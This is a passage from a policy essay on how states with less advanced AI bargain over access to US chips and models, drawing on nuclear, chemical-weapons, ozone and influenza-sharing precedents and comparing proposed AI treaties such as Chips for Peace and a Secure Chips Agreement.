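The invitation could become valuable because it would give Singapore a say in what the standard covers. Helberg said governments need to know who is using a chip remotely as well as where it is. Singapore has run joint model tests with the American and British AI institutes, so it has the expertise to propose safety requirements too, but it hasn't announced any plan to do so.

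Singapore's home affairs ministry says the FBI and the US Justice Department did little to help its own investigation despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

#### Indonesia

Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, said her country was a friend of the United States and had consistently positioned itself as "a nonaligned country" (The Jakarta Post, *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). On 27 November she announced three steps: a common position across ministries, stronger oversight of data centres, and talks with Washington to keep access for companies that follow the rules.

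The second step could matter for AI safety. JawaPos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reports that Indonesia is asking data centres to know who their customers are and how those customers use the computing power. The American rule mostly concerns who owns the customer. An operator that followed Indonesia's approach might notice an undeclared training run by a company with no Chinese owners. For now, the minister is only encouraging operators to collect this information.

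#### Thailand

Shortly before the US export rule came out, Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, said that American policy was unlikely to affect his country. After it came out, the vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them. She told CNBC that Thailand would have to talk to the United States "to make sure that the chips are coming", according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*.

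聯合新聞網's *美國收緊AI晶片管制*, a Taiwanese news report, cites Chinese and Japanese companies in Bangkok as saying that some investors had paused their plans. An industry representative said in 聯合新聞網's *美晶片管制牽動AI布局* that, fortunately for Thailand, it had only just begun allocating electricity to new data centres, so many operators had not yet signed contracts with Chinese customers and could still look for other customers.

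#### Brazil

Brazil did the least. Its officials were considering whether to challenge the US restrictions on chip sales or negotiate, but had decided nothing and were not especially worried, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. They recognised that American control over supply gave Washington a lot of influence.

The economist Igor Lucena worries that Brazil can't make the most advanced chips and would struggle to find them elsewhere, according to Tribuna do Paraná's *EUA impõem restrições à venda de chips avançados para o Brasil*. He also thinks the US rule restricting chip sales to Brazil reflects American displeasure with the country's regulation of technology companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives only the risk of diversion as its reason. If Lucena is right about the motive, better customs checks alone would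 not get Brazil off the list.

The Southeast Asian governments each responded on their own. Habib Dzakwan, a researcher at CSIS Indonesia, suggested in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* that his country should also coordinate with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Tighter enforcement in all four countries would be worth far more to the United States than enforcement in only three, because smugglers could move most of their trade to the fourth. But Singapore, which has the best record, may expect better terms if it negotiates alone.

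### India

India received access to American chips mainly through older commitments and changes in US policy. After India joined three of the four main international export control groups, the United States moved it into Country Group A:5 alongside close allies in 2018. India had aligned its controls on weapons-related technology with those of other countries and got easier trade in return.

The chip caps in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule applied to India. The Trump administration later abandoned the rule without requiring anything from India. According to A&O Shearman, the regional licence requirement in the November 2026 rule excludes Group A:5, and India is not among the five countries added to the requirement. Indian data centres still need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

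India has since used its market and its diplomatic influence. In early February 2026 it agreed to a trade framework with the United States that lowered American tariffs. The two governments also said they would greatly increase trade in AI chips, but they gave no quantity. Later that month India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and joined the US-led Pax Silica alliance. Membership in the alliance is not legally binding.

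American companies have made firmer plans. Google has promised to invest $15 billion in India and Microsoft $17.5 billion, much of it in data centres. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. These investments bring computing power into India, but American companies will own much of it and remain subject to orders from the US government.

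At the summit, India pressed for wider access to AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration calling for affordable access to computing power and data. The declaration is voluntary and didn't commit the United States to license any chip exports, or any developer to keep a model available.

### Kenya

Kenya offered geothermal power and land. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion plan for the country. The plan included a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in the Rift Valley, AI models in Swahili and English, an innovation laboratory, training and better internet connections.

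This is one of the broadest packages that an African state has negotiated, and it covers several of the requests listed earlier. But the parties signed a letter of intent, which doesn't oblige anyone to build the data centre. Kenya also can't easily supply what it offered. The companies planned to start with 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt. The full project would need power equal to roughly 43 percent of Kenya's peak demand in 2025, which was about 2.3 gigawatts.

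Kenya would host the chips, and foreign companies would decide what ran on them. The announcement included a promise of secure cloud services, but no right to keep using a particular model or to be notified of incidents.

### Bargaining as a group

The G77 has 134 members in a General Assembly of 193, so it can pass an ordinary resolution on its own. This gives it considerable influence over what the UN creates, but Assembly resolutions don't require states to supply technology.

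In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four seats between them. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The Dialogue produces a co-chairs' summary, which does not bind governments. The resolution excludes military AI, so states that want limits on autonomous weapons have to pursue them elsewhere.

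Developing countries have found money harder to obtain than seats. During negotiations over the UN's Global Digital Compact in 2024, they pushed for a fund to help them build AI capacity, but the final text included only a request for voluntary financing options. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the New Delhi summit that such a fund should aim for $3 billion. An equal split among the G77's members would give each about $22 million, enough for training and a modest computing centre but far less than the cost of a leading AI cluster.

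American opposition limits what the group can achieve. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. A vote has little effect on a government that controls the chips and rejects the forum's authority. Votes in standards bodies may matter more, because trade law gives weight to international standards, but poorer states often can't afford to send anyone.

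#### China's offer

China has offered states with less advanced AI training, shared technology and a larger role in governance. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored its UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity. China then promised ten training programmes by the end of 2025 and worked with Zambia to set up a group of like-minded countries at the UN.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based provisionally in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to share AI with developing countries and coordinate rules. The proposal did not specify how much computing power any member would receive, which is unsurprising because China itself is short of advanced chips.

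China's most useful contribution so far has probably been its open-weight models, which a government can use without joining an organisation or worrying about losing access. But they offer no protection against misuse by others who download them.

China supports the G77 but does not consider itself a full member, and its interests in the group also conflict. It can help poorer states win votes against the United States, but it sells them technology and may not want them to demand strict testing of Chinese models.

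| Party | Obtained | Only promised or declared |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Talks on the November rule | A 19 percent tariff ceiling; consideration of its cooperation on export controls |
| Singapore | Talks and industry briefings on the rule | Continued trusted access; a role in shaping a data centre standard |
| Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No published change in terms | Indonesia and Thailand plan talks with Washington; Brazil has not decided |
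| India | Freedom from the regional licence requirement | More trade in AI chips; affordable access to compute |
| Kenya | A letter of intent | A data centre, laboratory and training |
| G77 | A scientific panel and a yearly Dialogue | A capacity-building fund |

### The virus-sharing precedent

Indonesia has won a much better bargain before, over influenza. Since the 1950s, countries had sent virus samples to laboratories in a World Health Organization (WHO) network. The laboratories used the samples to track the disease and prepare vaccines, and passed candidate vaccine viruses to manufacturers. The countries that supplied the samples had no right to any of the vaccine.

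By 2006 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more people in Indonesia than anywhere else. Indonesia's government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Wealthy countries had already reserved much of the world's capacity to make pandemic vaccines, so Indonesians might have been unable to buy the vaccine.

In early 2007 Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending virus samples and said the country had sovereignty over its viruses. Critics replied that she was endangering everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could miss a dangerous mutation. Indonesia sent a few samples after talks with the WHO but withheld most while governments negotiated.

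The negotiations took four years. In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which works in three steps:

1. Countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic with the WHO's laboratories, under standard terms.
2. A manufacturer that wants the material signs a contract with the WHO. It chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, selling another 10 percent at affordable prices, or licensing its technology to developing countries.
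3. Manufacturers that use the network also pay a yearly contribution, set at $28 million in total, or about half the network's running costs. The WHO spends most of it on helping countries prepare.

The contracts bind the companies, although the framework is not a treaty. The WHO has used these contracts to secure more than 400 million doses for a future pandemic. No influenza pandemic has yet tested whether companies and their governments would deliver the doses.

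#### Why it worked

Indonesia controlled virus samples that other countries urgently needed and couldn't replace. Vaccines work best when they match the strain that is spreading, and the newest samples were in Indonesian hospitals. Withholding them cost Indonesia little money, and every rich country had reason to fear the virus.

The demand was also easy to write into a contract, since the WHO can count doses. An organisation that both sides already used could hold the samples and sign the agreements. Other developing countries supported Indonesia, and their case grew stronger in 2009, when wealthy states bought most of the early swine flu vaccine.

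AI lacks most of these conditions. No country with less advanced AI has the equivalent of a virus sample that every developer needs. Its data is useful, but a developer can usually build a good model without it. A similar problem arose with influenza, because the 2011 framework covered physical samples but largely left open how to treat genetic sequences, and a laboratory can now work from a sequence sent over the internet. AI data and model weights are digital from the start, so they can be sent the same way.

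The benefits are also harder to define. A safe model can't be divided into shares the way a supply of vaccine can, so a promise to deliver 10 percent of one would mean nothing. States could ask for a share of computing time, which is easy to count, but this would give them access rather than protection.

The closest equivalent to a virus sample may be evidence of an AI incident. If criminals use a modified open-weight model to attack hospitals in Jakarta, the hospitals' records may be the only good evidence of a new technique. Other countries would want those records to defend themselves, and Indonesia could ask for help with its defences in return for sharing them. Indonesia would have less to bargain with if the model were hosted, because the developer would have its own records. Withholding the evidence could also delay a fix that Indonesia needs.

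### Playing the United States against China

Many governments hope that rivalry between America and China will get them better offers. Investment in Southeast Asia is the best evidence of this. In 2023 Singapore divided four permits for new data centres equally between American and Chinese groups, according to Hindustan Times' *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab*. In the Malaysian state of Johor, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to invest $2.7 billion, and the American company Oracle more than $6.5 billion. Oracle supplied much of its computing power in the region to ByteDance.

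Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit in data centre investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Cheap land and power and proximity to Singapore helped, but the Malaysian state of Johor would have attracted much less if it had turned away either Chinese customers or American suppliers.

The same arrangement attracted American restrictions. In January 2025, analysts on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about technology and China, described Chinese companies' use of Malaysian data centres as a red flag. One cited YTL Power, a Malaysian company working with Nvidia on one site and with the Chinese operator GDS next door. The November 2026 rule targeted this sort of business, and YTL Power's shares fell almost 10 percent the day after the rule was announced.

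None of the five countries has reported a Chinese restriction in response to the new checks, so the record so far supports only half of the critics' claim that hedging brings restrictions from both powers. China has issued warnings. It condemned the November rule but directed its threat at the United States, expressed serious concern to Malaysia about the 2025 trade agreement, and warned countries in general against making deals with Washington at China's expense. Beijing may act differently if the five countries start turning away large numbers of Chinese customers.

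Aligning with Washington has not guaranteed better treatment. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and 11 months later Washington put it under the same licence requirement as Brazil. The requirement also covered Malaysia, which had promised to align with every American export control. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment and eventually got approvals for large chip purchases, but it also brought Emirati capital on a scale that few states can match.

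Hedging seems to work better with companies than with governments. Oracle and ByteDance could both profit from Johor, but American officials saw the combination as a danger. A threat to switch to Chinese models is also more convincing than a threat to switch to Chinese chips, because the models are free to download and only months behind, while Huawei can supply only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. A state with less advanced AI therefore has a better chance of getting American developers to guarantee access to their models than of getting Washington to relax its terms for chips, although only Washington can make such a guarantee reliable.

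## Treaties and proposals that exchange access for safeguards

The exchanges described so far mostly involve two governments, or a government and a company. Several treaties extend a similar exchange to most of the world by allowing states to trade in a sensitive good only if they accept the treaty's rules. The treaties on nuclear material, toxic chemicals and the ozone layer have been in force for decades, and proposals for AI treaties often borrow from them.

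### Nuclear exports under inspection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help one another develop it.

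Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any state other than the five nuclear-weapon states only if the IAEA can inspect the material involved. This condition applies even if the recipient never joined the treaty.

But Article III.2 covered the exported item, not the buyer's whole nuclear programme. A state outside the treaty could import a reactor, accept inspections of it, and run an uninspected one nearby to make material for weapons. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s on a promise of peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, the group decided that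 buyers other than the five nuclear-weapon states would have to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities before any new sale.

In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full inspection requirement it had upheld for 16 years. India was a large market, and Washington wanted it as a partner. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection by 2014, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, it gained access to foreign uranium and reactors without joining the NPT or giving up its weapons. Supporters thought partial inspection was better than none. Critics objected that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs, and Pakistan asked for the same treatment.

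Suppliers can also ask for more than the treaty requires. In a 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel on its territory, two activities that can produce material for bombs. In return, it got access to American nuclear technology and a clause that lets it seek new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a better deal. A state negotiating over AI chips could ask for a similar clause, so that agreeing early doesn't leave it with worse terms than states that agree later.

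Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since several states that could have built a bomb had American protection instead. It also failed in some cases. Iraq was a member and hid its programme from inspectors, who at the time mostly visited declared sites. North Korea joined, gained nuclear expertise and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the United Nations still does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, but North Korea has built weapons anyway.

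### Trade in toxic chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for everyone. Its trade rules depend on how useful a chemical is for weapons and how much industry needs it:

- **Schedule 1** lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Members may transfer small amounts to one another for purposes such as research and medicine, and none to outsiders.
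- **Schedule 2** includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in inks. Members have not been allowed to trade these chemicals with outsiders since 2000.
- **Schedule 3** includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that now goes into plastics. Members may sell it to an outsider whose government certifies what it is for, who will use it, and that nobody will pass it on.

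The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits put pressure on suppliers as well as buyers. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

Almost every state has joined, and members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. International inspectors routinely check chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, although none is known to have done so.

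The trade rules did not stop Syria from using chlorine as a weapon after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. In 2021 the other members suspended its right to vote. The convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its trade limits can only cover chemicals that countries can restrict without disrupting essential uses. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because industry uses enormous amounts of it, for example to purify water.

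Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have argued about what they get for joining. Article XI provides for the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and equipment for peaceful purposes. Iran and others complain that the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western exporters, still applies stricter controls to states that have accepted every inspection. The exporters reply that membership alone doesn't prove compliance.

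### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, starting with the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Under Article 4, members stopped importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and, after an amendment, stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports of refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. These bans did not apply to a non-member that could show it was complying with the protocol.

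The protocol also required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The members decided in 1993 that a ban was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell how a finished circuit board had been made.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got ten extra years to comply. India and China still refused to join. They expected hundreds of millions of their citizens to buy refrigerators, and saw no reason to pay more for substitutes when rich countries had caused the problem. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if both countries joined. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

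The two countries refused to join even though the 1987 text already included the trade ban, so the money was probably decisive. But the ban helped, because staying out meant losing more trade as other countries joined, particularly for a country that hoped to export refrigerators. Affordable substitutes also made the phase-out easier than many had feared.

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, members combined limits on its exports with money to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs in 2000. Atmospheric monitoring later revealed a violation that no government had reported. In 2018 scientists noticed that one CFC was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected, and they traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities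 cracked down, and emissions fell.

The protocol is also unusually easy to update. Members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds all members, including those that voted against it.

### What made the treaties work

All three treaties restrict a fairly short list of goods that customs officers and inspectors can recognise. Inspectors can also measure kilograms of plutonium, tonnes of a chemical or the concentration of a gas in the air. These measurements are imperfect, as Iraq showed, but governments that distrust each other can at least agree on what they are measuring.

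The suppliers also had to act together. Article III.2 of the NPT did not stop competing exporters from selling to states with uninspected facilities. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group later agreed not to make such sales, but then granted India a waiver.

The treaties differ most in how they reward members. The ozone fund paid specific costs and was overseen by a committee with equal numbers of developed and developing countries. The NPT promised cooperation without specifying how much, and developing countries have complained for decades about what they received.

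A simple example shows how a trade ban and a fund reinforce each other. Suppose a country could earn 60 by trading a controlled good with the whole world, and complying with the treaty would cost it 20. Under the ban, members and outsiders cannot trade with each other. If states with a share m of the trade have joined, the country gets 60m − 20 by joining and 60(1 − m) by staying out, so it gains by joining once m exceeds two-thirds. If a fund pays the whole cost of complying, it gains by joining once m exceeds one-half. The fund therefore gives countries a reason to join while m is between one-half and two-thirds, and above two-thirds the trade ban is enough without it.

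An agreement on AI chips would start well past that point if all the present suppliers joined, because American companies design the chips that provide nearly all of the world's AI computing power. With m at 0.9, joining is worth 34 and staying out is worth only 6. The incentive to join an agreement on models would be much weaker, since outsiders could still download open weights.

### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

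*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a package of three commitments. Members would regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, share its benefits widely, and stop non-members from undermining either effort. The United States and its democratic allies would start the agreement, and most states willing to accept the whole package could join. The name refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the IAEA.

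An international organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their intelligence services to look for violations. A state that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software. The standards would cover only models with dangerous capabilities, leaving everything else to national law.

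O'Keefe suggests that recipient countries could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training, and cash. He wants these countries to lead in defining what they receive. He also warns against giving a state anything it could keep after breaking the agreement, such as chips or model weights.

A related proposal follows the NPT more closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members could export large quantities of the best chips only to states that complied with the safeguards of an International AI Agency. A state that fell short could regain access by complying. Unlike the published terms of American chip licences, these safeguards would concern the models themselves, and could eventually include a risk assessment before a large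 training run and independent tests before release.

Belfield thinks the threat to cut off supplies would work because chips go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier. A country content to run older models could withstand a cutoff for longer. He expects such an agency to begin with American allies and without China, partly because China objects to the existing controls and partly because the US government fears espionage.

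### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. It would check whether each state had adequate rules for civilian AI and enforced them. National regulators would handle the detailed supervision of developers.

Participating states would then refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell that state specialised chips and other inputs.

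The plan's most original idea is that states might have to adopt these trade restrictions to get certified. Treaties often fail because each member leaves it to others to punish violations. Here, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certification, so members would enforce the restrictions by default. Trager and colleagues admit that this requirement would make the plan harder to launch, and that the departure of one large market could lead many others to leave.

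They sketch three kinds of licence that national regulators might issue: for models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, for companies that use a lot of computing power to train models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The thresholds would need regular revision. A data centre with just under 1,000 Nvidia H100s, running at 40 percent of their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, could perform 10^24 operations in about 15 days. The developer of a model trained there would need a licence, but the licensing rules would not require the data centre to report it.

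Certification has precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits states' oversight of air safety and helps those that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force puts states with weak rules against money laundering on public lists, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 percent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They caution that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen. An AI certificate could have the same weakness, since a state could pass good laws and still host a dangerous model.

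Small states could ask the organisation to monitor their companies, which would save them the cost of building a regulator. They would have to accept the standards in return for these savings and open markets. Military AI would be outside the system, so a certificate would not cover autonomous weapons.

### Sharing benefits in return for safeguards

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of benefit a state could share: resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training; access to finished systems; and money, such as a portion of companies' profits or of tax revenue. A leading state could make any of these conditional on joining a safety agreement. The paper presents options rather than a draft treaty, so the parties would have to decide who judges compliance and when the benefits stop.

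Sharing might also persuade a country to stay out of a dangerous race, if it expected to gain more from the shared benefits than from its own crash programme. But Dennis and colleagues note that giving a trailing state advanced technology could instead bring it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile. Money and access to finished systems seem less likely to have this effect than training methods or large clusters of chips.

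One proposal is to start with help that poses little risk to the supplier, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals. The supplier might get little in return, however. A country that already expects broadband from a development bank has no reason to accept inspections in exchange for it.

The "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in *International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* combines benefit sharing with trade limits on uncertified states. It would let an international network of AI safety institutes audit the most advanced models and pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. A government would have to let foreign experts halt a model's development at one of its leading companies, which goes much further than the institutes' joint tests so far.

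#### A US–China agreement to halt

Another proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would use access to support a ban on developing AI much smarter than humans. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval for those above 10^22, and outlaws some research on algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

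Coalition members could keep using existing AI, and the coalition could offer access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would control exports of chips and the means to make them, and could respond to holdouts with sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt dangerous projects. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and the United States and China would also gather their own evidence.

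The inspectors would have to monitor a great many chips, because the plan would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 restricts Chinese remote access starting at the equivalent of 758 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10^24 operations but nine days to reach 10^22. The limit would make secret large runs impractical, though someone could still carry out smaller ones without the required approval.

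Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such a halt and that the United States would give up its lead. Neither government has shown any interest in one.

#### How a limit would end

A state will hesitate to accept limits on AI if it can't tell when they will end. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends that an agreement capping the computing power used in training have a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should allow members to raise the cap.

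Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. The reasoning is that an outsider might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. If the agreement supplied chips, it should also suspend deliveries as soon as a state gave notice, so that the state could not stockpile them before leaving.

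Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. This motive may be enough for a state that expects to need partners, but North Korea, which had little reputation to lose, left the NPT.

### The proposals compared with the treaties

| Agreement or proposal | Who checks | What members get | What outsiders lose | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA | Cooperation on nuclear energy | Uninspected nuclear supplies | Report to the UN Security Council; suppliers may stop exports |
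| Chemical Weapons Convention | Its own inspectors | Trade in listed chemicals | Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals; easy access to Schedule 3 | Possible loss of rights; referral to the UN |
| Montreal Protocol | Members' reports, with independent monitoring of the air | Trade; a fund for poorer members | Listed chemicals and products containing them | Help first, then possible loss of trade rights |
| O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | International experts and other members | Models, computing capacity, training or cash | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing, risky models | Expulsion and loss of access |
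| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | International AI Agency | The best chips | Large quantities of those chips | Loss of access until the state complies |
| Certification, from Trager and colleagues | International AI Organization | Open markets, help with regulation | Sales of AI-dependent goods; possibly chips | Loss of certificate |
| Benefit sharing, from Dennis and colleagues | For the parties to decide | Resources, access or money | The shared benefits | For the parties to decide |
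| Halt on superintelligence, from Scher and colleagues | Technical body; the US and China separately | Security, AI for permitted uses | Chips and the means to make them | Sanctions, visa bans, disruption of projects |

Chips meet the first test fairly well because they are physical, only a few companies make them, and regulators already have a way to measure their computing power. AI-dependent goods are harder to identify. If engineers in an uncertified state used an AI system to design a car, the finished car might show no sign of it, and the Montreal Protocol's members gave up on a similar ban for circuit boards. The certification plan would probably have to start with AI services and products that openly contain a model. Exporters of other goods would then have less reason to press their governments to get certified.

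Joint action by suppliers looks feasible for now because the essential ones are in a handful of countries that already coordinate export controls. But most of these proposals assume suppliers will use the controls to obtain safeguards. In practice, the United States has waived or loosened chip controls in exchange for investment and revenue, much as the nuclear suppliers made an exception for India.

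Compliance with the proposals would be harder to measure than compliance with the treaties, because every proposal except a simple cap on computing has to rely on safety tests whose results experts may dispute. A treaty could begin with obligations that inspectors can check more easily, such as reporting every training run above a threshold and giving evaluators access before release. Meeting these obligations would not guarantee safety, but violations would be fairly clear.

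The AI proposals are still vague about payment. O'Keefe admits that arms control bodies are often short of money and that Chips for Peace would need a large budget. The ozone fund could calculate what a factory had to spend to replace CFCs. An AI fund could similarly pay for the staff, security and inspections that a treaty required. Those expenses would be much easier to estimate than a "fair share" of AI's benefits.

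### Objections to a bargain over AI

Many critics first object that AI has far more ordinary uses than enriched uranium. A cluster of chips may predict the weather one week and train a model that can attack computer networks the next. O'Keefe agrees but argues that the rules should cover only the largest concentrations of computing power and models with dangerous capabilities. Belfield adds that the chips in question are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. The chemical treaty shows that trade limits can work for some goods with civilian uses, but not for chlorine. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters will be able to train dangerous models, and a fixed threshold will miss more of them. An AI treaty would therefore need something like the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, so that members could lower the threshold without negotiating a new treaty.

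Another objection is that software is easy to copy. A state that has used up its uranium must return to the supplier for more, whereas a stolen or published model can keep working indefinitely. Proponents answer that a treaty should require strong protection for weights and control the hardware needed to run the best models at scale. These measures would help with models that developers keep secret. For open-weight models, China would have to join and agree to test new ones before publishing them.

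#### Competing suppliers

Suppliers may also undercut one another to win customers. Trager and colleagues point to the "no undercut" policies of existing export control groups, which are meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from going to another. Competition evidently doesn't make agreement impossible, though. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* observes that the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while their companies competed to sell nuclear power abroad.

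The Cold War example gives the most reason for hope when both rivals benefit from limiting a technology's spread. It is less clear that China would gain from a chip agreement written by American allies. O'Keefe says China would seriously weaken his plan if it developed an independent chip industry and stayed out. China makes too few chips to supply much of the world in the next two years, so the founders have some time, but they would do better to invite China before it can offer non-members another source of chips. Belfield argues that his agreement should antagonise China less than the present controls do, because it would at least give China a way to get them loosened.

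#### Sharing without spreading danger

Giving more countries the means to build powerful AI could create more places where accidents, theft or misuse can happen. The usual answer is to share access to models without handing over the weights or the chips. A supplier can monitor hosted use and stop it after a breach, which fits O'Keefe's requirement that a state shouldn't be able to leave and keep the benefits.

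The recipient could then lose the model overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Dennis and colleagues recognise that a leading state could break its promises or use the benefits to coerce others, and they call for ways to hold it to account. An agreement could let an independent panel decide whether an emergency justified a cut-off without notice. It could also have the supplier provide part of the benefits in cash, which the recipient can't use to steal a model and the supplier can't withdraw after paying.

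#### A permanent hierarchy?

The political objection to such a bargain is that it would turn today's technological lead into a legal right. The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the rest submit to inspection, and India has always called this discriminatory. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) warns that AI benefit sharing also takes place within existing imbalances of power. Even a quota can cause offence, and an industry source told the Carnegie Endowment that national chip caps could become a "trustometer" showing how much Washington trusted each country.

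Belfield accepts that countries such as Saudi Arabia could resent the conditions, but points out that chip controls already divide the world and will probably remain. Under his agreement, excluded states would at least know what they had to do. Trager and colleagues would reserve seats on the governing board for whichever states have the most advanced AI at the time, while still giving other states a voice. Seats could therefore change hands as countries caught up, although that would be hard for a state that couldn't buy chips.

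The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a better approach, because its main obligations are the same for every member. The United States and Russia had to destroy their own stockpiles and admit inspectors. Chips for Peace is closer to the convention than to the NPT, since American developers would have to meet the same standards as developers in any other member state. The November 2026 chip rule, by contrast, favours American companies in Malaysia over local ones. States with less advanced AI would have good reason to insist that outside evaluators test American models before anyone inspects data centres in places such as Johor.
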